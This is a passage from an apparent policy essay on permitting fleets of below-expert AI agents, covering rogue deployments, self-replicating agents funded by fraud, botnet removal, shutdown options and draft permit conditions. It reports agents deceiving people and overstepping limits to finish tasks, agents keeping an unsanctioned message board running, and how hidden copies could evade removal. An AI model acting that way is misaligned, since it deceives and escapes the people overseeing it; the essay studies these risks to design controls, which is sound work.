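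Agents running open weights on scattered machines are the hardest to stop. Barnett and colleagues write that finding them could be effectively impossible, and that it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. Governments might also hesitate to act before they knew whom they were dealing with. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organization RAND, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

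### What METR found inside four companies

The best evidence on agents inside a company comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

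METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It added that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The main reason is that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that a hidden deployment needs a long series of good decisions without a catastrophic mistake. An agent in hiding may get only one chance, whereas an agent guessing passwords can fail a thousand times and learn from each failure.

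Other tests suggest the same weakness in judgment. The company Andon Labs had an AI run a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic estimated that the company would catch a rogue agent within days, or weeks at most, because the agent would have to do so much to achieve anything.

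METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. A rogue deployment at that time would therefore more likely have come from an agent seeking extra computing power for its task than from one planning to take over.

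These conclusions depend on what the companies shared. Any company could have left the project without public notice, and the companies could remove private information from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central to its assessment. It stands by its conclusions and did not need the companies' approval to publish them.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. By July, OpenAI's agents had kept an unsanctioned message board running for several days around the attack on Hugging Face.

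The finding is fairly reassuring about below-expert agents. If the strongest agents of early 2026 couldn't survive a determined effort to shut them down, weaker ones should do no better against the same defenders. But the applicant is a small company, and its defenders probably include nobody whose job is to look for hidden copies. An authority could test those defenders by having an inspector start a few harmless, unlisted copies on the applicant's servers and counting the days until the staff find them.

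### The rogue replication model and its critics

METR had earlier studied agents that escape from companies altogether. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (2024) considered agents that obtain a model's weights, earn money, and use it to buy computing power and run more copies. They found no decisive barrier to these agents together doing as much work as thousands or even millions of people.

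One possible source of income was business email fraud, which Americans reported losing about $2.8 billion to in 2024. A population of agents that took 5 percent of that would have about $140 million a year, enough to rent roughly 8,000 H100 chips at two dollars an hour. Those chips could run about 600,000 copies of the applicant's agent.

Clymer and colleagues thought authorities might struggle to shut down agents spread over many hidden clusters of chips. Small clusters don't use enough power to stand out, and if each one operates separately, finding one doesn't lead investigators to the rest. But the three researchers disagreed about whether weak agents would ever reach a dangerous scale. Reaching it takes some skill in software and security, and the agents would have to compete with human criminals who already have that skill.

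Much of the debate had taken place months earlier, in response to the May 2024 post *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*. The post argued that an agent able to pay for itself and adapt would be impossible to eradicate, because it would only have to survive in one place to spread again. It gave a 60 percent chance that agents able to hide and resist shutdown would lead to a gradual and irreversible loss of control. It also accepted that early versions would probably be "very dumb", and that people could stop these agents if they caused enough disruption.

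One critic replied that such agents would operate on the fringes of society, hunted and short of computing power, while AI companies kept moving ahead of them. This critic was more concerned about the millions of models that people would deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks. Another participant was only about 60 percent confident that people would hunt down all autonomous agents.

Another reply was that companies will run the same kinds of agents legally, and competition will push the price of their work down toward the cost of computing. Hidden agents would then struggle to earn enough to keep running, because they also have to pay for staying hidden. This is a good argument about honest work, but it is much weaker for fraud, where the victim isn't comparing prices.

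Critics also argued that a population becomes easier to detect as it grows. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance per week of exposing itself. With ten copies, the chance of detection in a given week is about 1 percent, but with 10,000 copies somebody will almost certainly notice. The critics are right about detection, but detecting some copies doesn't mean defenders can remove the rest. If the copies run in separate clusters, each discovery lets defenders remove only one cluster. A population that doubles every four weeks keeps growing unless defenders remove about 16 percent of it every week.

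Small open-weight models have now copied themselves between poorly protected machines in laboratory tests, which was only a forecast in 2024. This evidence, from 2026, makes that part of the model more plausible. But earning money looks harder than it is in the model. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of four runs. That is only one test, and presumably of legal business rather than fraud, but Claude Opus 4.7 was far stronger than the applicant's model.

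Agents that steal computing power instead of renting it don't need an income, so a worm on other people's machines is a more likely threat from weak agents than a hidden business with its own data centers. People have been removing worms from infected machines since Robert Morris released one in 1988.

### How long it took to remove botnets

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used. It infected millions of machines and joined them into a botnet, a network its makers could control remotely. Every day the worm generated a list of web addresses and checked them for instructions. The Conficker Working Group, made up of companies and researchers, tried to register or block those addresses before the makers could use them. The makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a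 day, so the group had to get help from organizations that manage addresses in more than a hundred countries.

The group largely succeeded in cutting the makers off, but it couldn't clean the infected machines, which belonged to millions of people who mostly didn't know about the worm. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that about a million machines still had Conficker six years later, and that national campaigns to clean up infected computers had made no visible difference.

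The operators of Emotet, another botnet, broke into computers through email attachments and sold the access to other criminals. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers, and in April they used the botnet's update system to delete Emotet from the infected machines. The removal was far more thorough than Conficker's, but Emotet was spreading again by November, with help from a different botnet. Some of the people behind it were still free and had the code.

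Defenders halted Conficker but left computers infected, and Emotet returned after they had cleaned it up. Either failure could happen with agents. The weights of a popular open-weight model are on thousands of computers whose owners have done nothing wrong, so no police operation could collect them all. A small number of surviving agents can also grow back into a large population. If defenders remove 99 percent of a population that doubles every four weeks and then stop looking, it returns to its former size in about six months. Removing 99.9 percent would delay that by only about three more months.

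Agents would be easier to remove than a botnet in one respect. The Conficker botnet could run unnoticed on almost any office computer, but an agent that carries its own model usually needs a machine with a powerful GPU. There are fewer of those machines, and their owners are more likely to notice that something else is using them.

Agents would be worse than Conficker in another respect. After the Working Group cut off Conficker's makers, the remaining copies were mostly idle because they received no instructions. An agent with its own model doesn't need instructions, so each remaining copy could keep working and perhaps look for another way to spread. Defenders would have to remove almost all the copies or fix almost all the machines they could spread to. Fixing the machines is more dependable because it also protects them from the next worm, but Conficker spread even though a fix for the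 flaw it used already existed.

### Measures of last resort

If ordinary methods failed, governments might consider disabling the infrastructure that the agents run on. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The walls of a data center might protect its chips, while power grids and communications could fail across whole regions. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

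Shutting down the internet would in principle prevent agents from spreading and coordinating, but its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. It has more than 1,000 points where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer judges a complete physical shutdown impossible in any useful time. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control and industrial plants, and would contain the agents without removing them.

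The third option is to release other AI programs, which would either find and delete the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs. This would do less collateral damage, and Vermeer considers it more likely to work. But nobody has built such programs, and they might also get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together before a crisis and put most of their effort into prevention. Vermeer assumes a much more dangerous opponent than a below-expert agent, one that is spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance and threatens a catastrophe. Weaker agents would be less able to work around a partial shutdown, and they depend on power stations and data centers that people run. Vermeer notes that narrower measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centers, would probably work better where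 authorities can identify specific targets.

These measures would usually cost more than the damage weak agents cause. The world economy produces more than $300 billion a day, so an internet shutdown that reduced output by only 1 percent would cost over $3 billion a day. The internet crime that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024 cost about $45 million a day. Agents could cause many times that much fraud before a shutdown became worthwhile. Weak agents on scattered machines might therefore persist for years, as botnets have, because ordinary methods can't remove all of them and nobody can justify extreme ones.

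Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes matching the response to the danger. The mildest measures include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next level includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. Only a threat to humanity's existence would justify turning off the power grid. At every level, people contain the AI, remove the threat, and only then lift the containment, because the incident can start again if they reconnect the machines too early.

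### When halting the agents costs too much

Agents can become hard to stop if enough people depend on them, even if the agents don't hide. In June 2024, attackers broke into CDK Global, whose software about 15,000 North American car dealers used for sales, repairs and accounts. CDK shut its own systems down quickly and without technical difficulty, but doing without them was expensive. For about two weeks many dealers worked with pen and paper, and the consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated dealers' losses at about $1 billion, or nearly $5,000 per dealer per day.

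The applicant would face a similar choice whenever it suspected a fault. Halting the agents is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *H* is the harm that a halt would prevent and *C* is what the halt costs. Suppose the bank's limit of $5,000 a day per copy is in place, so that the fleet can lose at most $100 million a day in wrong payments.

| Situation | Cost of a one-day halt per customer | Cost for 20,000 customers | Probability of a serious fault that justifies a halt |
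|---|---|---|---|
| Customers still have a clerk who can take over | $50 | $1 million | Over 1% |
| The clerks have left | $1,000 | $20 million | Over 20% |
| Customers lose as much as CDK's dealers did | $5,000 | $100 million | None, because the halt costs at least as much as the fault |

The last row is an extreme case, because most small firms would lose less in a day than a car dealer. The agents and the off switch are the same in the first two rows, but in the second the customers no longer have an alternative. Early in a fault, when the evidence is weakest, an operator might reasonably halt the agents in the first situation and let them run in the second.

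Gruetzemacher counts this kind of dependence as an accidental form of loss of control. People might forget how to do the work, lose control of infrastructure or be unable to agree to switch the systems off. The idea comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system rebelling.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people's interests. Competition puts any company or country that holds back alone at a disadvantage. Losses in one area also worsen losses in others, since people with less economic power have less political influence to protect themselves.

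Critics reply that people would have capable AI to help them too. If it did what they wanted, it could warn them about the trend and help them organize against it. They add that people wouldn't lose their votes or property just because they had stopped working. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because competition could still lead to a result nobody wanted even if each AI served its user faithfully. The disagreement is mostly about how well people can coordinate, and there is little evidence about how well they would do so in a society that relies heavily on AI.

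The full argument concerns AI that can replace people in almost every role, so it applies only partly to below-expert agents. Institutions still need experts while agents remain below that level. But the applicant sells routine office work, and a firm can come to depend on an agent that is no better than the clerk it replaced. A capability limit might even encourage this dependence if customers assume that a weak agent is safe to rely on.

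The remedy is to keep *C* low. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know beforehand that the harm will be manageable. Netflix has long applied a similar principle with Chaos Monkey, a program that turns off its servers at random during working hours so that engineers have to build a service that can survive the loss.

An authority could require the applicant to halt its agents for one announced day every three months, while customers do the urgent work themselves. With clerks still available, each halt would cost customers about $1 million in total. The applicant would record which jobs failed and how long customers took to recover, and the authority could see whether the cost was rising. The authority could also limit how many firms in one trade or region rely on the same fleet. If every pharmacy in a city ordered its medicines through the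 applicant's agents, even a well-founded decision to halt them could leave patients without treatment.

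## Writing the limit and keeping it in force

Safeguards like these bind the applicant only once a permit lists them as conditions. Each condition should state a number or specify a particular thing, because an inspector cannot measure compliance with a phrase such as "adequate supervision".

### A draft permit

| Condition | Draft term | Risk it answers | Who can verify it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
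| Copies | At most 20,000 at once, including those of any company under the same control | Repeated attempts and shared failures | An inspector, from the gateway's list of active logins | Customers run the harness on their own machines |
| Rate | At most 350 actions a second, and payments of at most $5,000 a day per copy and $20 million for the fleet | Damage done before anyone reacts | The bank for payments, an inspector for the rest | Agents find a way around the gateway |
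| Connections | Listed mail, travel and payment services only, no calls to other models, and code only in a sealed workspace | Collusion, self-copying and borrowed skills | An inspector, with planted phrases and test messages | A permitted tool turns out to carry messages between copies |
| Model version | One set of weights and one harness, each with a fingerprint | An untested successor inherits access | An inspector, on the working machines | A server reports the old fingerprint |
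| Expiry | 15 weeks | Improvement since the assessment | The bank and email providers, if logins expire on the same day | The authority has a backlog and renews without testing |
| New assessment | After new weights, new kinds of tool, or more than 10 million tokens per task | Sudden gains in ability | An inspector, from logs and computing bills | The gain comes from a change that nobody listed |
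| Incident reports | Within a day for unauthorized access or a loss over $10,000, with monthly totals of smaller losses | Small harms that add up | The bank and customers, who can report directly | Nobody notices, or the applicant keeps quiet |
| Halt | All outside actions stop within a minute of the order | Failure of the other conditions | The authority, with surprise tests | Customers depend on the agents too much for anyone to give the order |

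The most dependable conditions are those an outsider can enforce without the applicant's help. For example, a bank can refuse a payment even if the applicant's software is faulty or its staff are dishonest. With only the limit per copy, the fleet could lose a billion dollars in ten days. With the fleet-wide limit of $20 million a day, losing that much would take at least fifty days.

Copies are harder to count. The number of chips is a poor guide because the same chips can run more agents as costs fall. The gateway's logins are a better measure. The applicant could also get around the limit by splitting its fleet between two companies, each with its own permit. The limit should therefore apply to the total number of agents under common control. American regulators do this in futures markets, where they add up the accounts under common control when limiting how many contracts a trader may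 hold.

Incident reporting is probably the weakest condition, because the applicant has to notice a problem and then be willing to report it. The authority can compare the applicant's reports with other records. If the applicant reports three wrong payments in a month when the bank reversed forty, it is either missing errors or not reporting them.

Private inspectors could do much of this work. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that rigid rules can't keep up with the technology and calls for a competitive market of independent verifiers. But inspectors who compete for the applicant's business have a reason to be lenient. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, researchers randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted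 less. An AI authority could choose and pay the applicant's inspectors in the same way.

The permit also needs penalties short of revocation. Revoking it would stop the office work of 20,000 firms, so an authority with no other penalty might ignore minor breaches. The permit could let the authority ban new customers for a month, or halve the payment limit until the applicant fixes the problem.

### Why the limit comes under pressure

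Even a well-drafted permit may not last. Aguirre warns that "we won't get to stay at roughly human level". He names three forces that would push AI further: developers compete for profit and power, users can't risk falling behind one another, and AI can help design better AI.

He is writing about systems above the applicant's level, but the first two forces also apply to office agents. Suppose each customer's agent attempts 50 jobs a day, and a clerk finishes the ones it can't do at a cost of $4 each. If the permitted agent leaves 15 percent of its jobs to the clerk and a stronger model leaves 5 percent, the stronger model saves each customer $20 a day, which is 32 times what a copy costs to run. Customers would press the applicant for the stronger model, and the applicant would press the authority for a higher limit.

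The applicant might also cheat by secretly switching models. Across 20,000 customers, the savings come to $400,000 a day. If the applicant charged customers for the full benefit, it could take in $42 million before a 15-week permit expired. A small company may not be worth that much, so a fine might not recover it all. With weekly fingerprint checks, the applicant would gain at most $2.8 million before an inspector found the new model, so frequent checks may deter cheating better than large fines.

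The third force seems weaker here, because a below-expert agent is unlikely to invent a better model. But stronger systems elsewhere can. AI researchers use frontier models in their work, and some of the results reach small open-weight models that the applicant can download to replace the agent.

Aguirre also points out that the three properties are hard to separate, since pushing hard on one tends to raise the others. A developer who trains an agent to work unsupervised for longer will probably also teach it to plan and correct its mistakes, which brings it closer to expert level. A rule that allows high autonomy but limits skill therefore has to prevent gains in skill that developers make partly by accident.

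The meaning of "expert level" can also change over time. Human experts now use AI, so their performance rises as AI improves. If assessors compare the agent with experts who have the latest tools, the permitted level will rise every year without anyone deciding to raise it. The permit should define the limit with fixed tests, such as a set of office tasks that skilled people completed without AI in 2026.

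Erosion of the limit is not inevitable. Aguirre writes that the move from AGI to superintelligence "is not a law of nature" and that people could still stop it if a few parties controlled the technology and felt no pressure to race. He thinks stopping it would be nearly impossible if highly autonomous systems were already widespread. Many companies can build and sell office agents, so these agents are closer to the second case.

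### The reply that AI is a normal technology

The best-developed alternative to Aguirre's view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, people's decisions to use them, and the products' wider spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a hospital may take years to change its procedures for a model that took months to train.

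Their 2025 guide to the argument, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, explains why rapid progress in the laboratory wouldn't remove these limits. AI causes benefit or harm when people put it to use, so banks, employers, courts and regulators can shape the result. Many limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system. For example, a better model can't raise its own payment limit at a bank. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect self-improvement to produce the runaway that Aguirre fears, and they think people can control AI without first solving how to give it the right values.

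This reply supports most of the draft permit. The limits on copies, payments and connections lie outside the model, so they would still restrain it if it were more capable than the assessor thought. The reply gives less support to the capability limit, which Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably consider less important than controls on use.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the normal-technology view that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough. In the applicant's business, both sides could be partly right. Customers may take a year to trust their first agent with payments, as the normal-technology view predicts, but a successor that inherits that agent's access skips this stage. The speed limits apply mainly to new uses of AI, and much less to upgrades of a system already in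 use. Tying permissions to one model version would restore some of the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more cautious about self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives self-improving AI as an example of one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that frontier agents had written for one of their tests.

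METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before is compatible with the previous result, because AI can speed up research that people direct without being able to do it alone. For the applicant's permit, the faster pace matters more, since it brings better models to download whether or not people still help make them.

### Open weights, the hardest case

The normal-technology argument is weakest for misuse, as its proponents acknowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt AI. Anyone with a suitable machine can download an open-weight model and use it the same day.

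Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago closed models first reached the scores that open ones have now. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the American model Amazon Ergo was 177. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

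Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But METR later put the doubling time for the leading models at 3.6 months, so closed models may have sped up since.

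Open models are therefore probably well past the applicant's limit. If the leading models have a time horizon of about a working week, and the best downloadable models are three to four and a half months behind, the downloadable models have a time horizon of roughly 17 to 22 hours. The permit in the worked example allows only eight. The authority would be forbidding a law-abiding company to use a model that anyone can download for free.

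Revoking a permit cancels the applicant's logins and payment rights, but it doesn't recall copies of the model's weights that other people hold. The limit binds companies that need customers, a bank account and a legal name, and it hardly affects a criminal who needs none of these. This is a reason to expect less from the permit, but it is still worth keeping because most of the harm from accidents, shared errors and excessive access would come from businesses like the applicant's, which have far more access to give their agents than a criminal does.

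Governments could act earlier by restricting which weights developers may publish. Aguirre proposes that open-weight models get no exemption from safety rules, and that assessors assume users will remove any safeguard they can. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban in one country would have limited effect while developers elsewhere kept publishing weights.

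Kapoor and Narayanan argue against such restrictions because the techniques for building AI are widely known. A government trying to keep capable models out of circulation would need ever more control over what companies and researchers may publish. Controls on nuclear weapons, by contrast, are at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They propose, for example, screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals, schools and power companies find their own security flaws.

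They measure how "extraordinary" an intervention is by three features: it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, it burdens people other than those who cause the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on publishing weights would have at least the first two. The applicant's permit also restricts activity before harm occurs, but it burdens the company that runs the agents, and a legislature could create it through normal lawmaking. Someone who accepts their argument against controlling models could still support permits for operators.

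Resilience and restriction also work better together, because even a short delay in releasing weights can be valuable if defenders use the time. Suppose software companies need three months to find and fix the flaws that a new closed model reveals, and hospitals need two more to install the fixes. A lag of six and a half months leaves defenders about six weeks to spare. With a lag of only three months, attackers would have a model of the same strength two months before the hospitals were ready.

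### What compute caps and metered chips can enforce

Rules about hardware are attractive because chips, unlike files, are hard to copy, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Besides the speed limit and the renewable license, Aguirre describes several controls that manufacturers could build in. A chip could work only with other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also produce cryptographic proof of which code, data and amount of computation went into training a model. A regulator could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the sender.

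These controls would be most useful against large training runs, which need thousands of chips in close communication for months. They would do little to restrain the applicant, whose model took about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is about 1/150 of the proposed cap and below the 10²⁵ at which Aguirre would require a report. The applicant's fleet runs at about a sixteenth of the reporting threshold for speed. A model this size also runs on a single chip, so limiting the connections between chips wouldn't stop it.

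Thresholds low enough to cover such models would also cover universities, hospitals and many other harmless users, and the problem gets worse with time. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, in about five and a half years developers could match a model trained at today's cap using only as much computation as the applicant's model took. Hardware also gets cheaper, by 30 percent a year according to a figure Aguirre cites. Enough of the newest chips to reach his speed threshold cost about $5 million in 2025. At that rate, equally fast hardware would cost about $840,000 five years later.

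His method of counting computation would help with fleets because it counts, for each output, all the computation that could have affected it, including the work of other models. If one copy reads another's notes, the computation behind those notes counts toward the reader's total, unless a person has significantly changed the notes in between. The measure therefore treats copies that share information more like a single large system, and copies that work separately as many small ones, which matches where the risk of coordination lies. But it would miss common-cause failures, in which separate copies fail together without exchanging anything.

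### What existing and proposed rules count

Most AI law applies to a model or its developer, and the strictest requirements apply to the most capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules that require frontier developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such rules largely do not apply to the applicant, because it didn't develop its model and the model isn't at the frontier.

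Two parts of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, matter here. One covers uses of AI. It classes systems that screen job candidates or assess loan eligibility as "high-risk" and requires that people be able to stop them. Chasing invoices and booking travel probably don't count as high-risk, so the applicant's main duty under this part would be to make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

The other part covers general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that make it a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which the applicant's did not. But the European Commission can also designate a smaller model, based on criteria that include its autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes a large reach once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which is the closest any of these rules comes to counting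 copies. The applicant has twice as many customers, but it is unclear whether customers of a product count as users of the model inside it. The resulting duties would also fall on the model's developer, who may not know about the applicant.

Aguirre criticizes the Act for weak enforcement against American companies and for not treating AGI as an unacceptable risk. The Act also took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.

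The United States has no comparable federal law, but three serious proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes an earlier version that scaled duties to the developer's size and covered only the few companies building the most advanced models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent organizations for testing.

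The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing frontier models. The Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses Aguirre's self-improvement argument. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete would grow 32-fold over those 18 months.

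A halting order is useful only if someone has built and tested a way to carry it out. Senator John Kennedy planned a separate "kill switch" bill in September, but Congress had no timetable for a vote on it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) is closer to the applicant's permit because it covers agents in use, whatever their capability. It advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can access, to keep named people responsible, to test and monitor the agent, and to tell users what it can do. An authority could turn much of this into permit conditions. But the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't limit the number of copies.

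| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would it cover the applicant? | Does it count copies or total effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties phased in | Lightly, unless customers use the agent for high-risk work | In part, through a model's number of business users |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Probably not | No sign of it |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Probably not | No sign of it |
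| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably not, though its model's developer might be liable | No sign of it |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Yes, as advice | No |

The Future of Life Institute's Tier 2 has a similar gap, because it limits the risk from each system separately. Suppose an authority permits 1,000 fleets, accepting a one in 10,000 chance per year that any given fleet causes major harm. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one fleet causes major harm is about 9.5 percent a year. Every applicant could follow the rules, and assessing each fleet separately would still not reveal the combined risk.

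The authority could set the total first and divide it among permit holders, as governments do when they cap a pollutant and issue allowances. It would also need a register of which model each fleet uses. If 400 of the 1,000 companies had chosen the same popular open-weight model, one misleading email might work on eight million agents. A cap on the copies of any one model, across all permit holders, would limit that shared failure. The cap would push some companies toward their second choice of model, and it wouldn't cover copies that people run without a permit.
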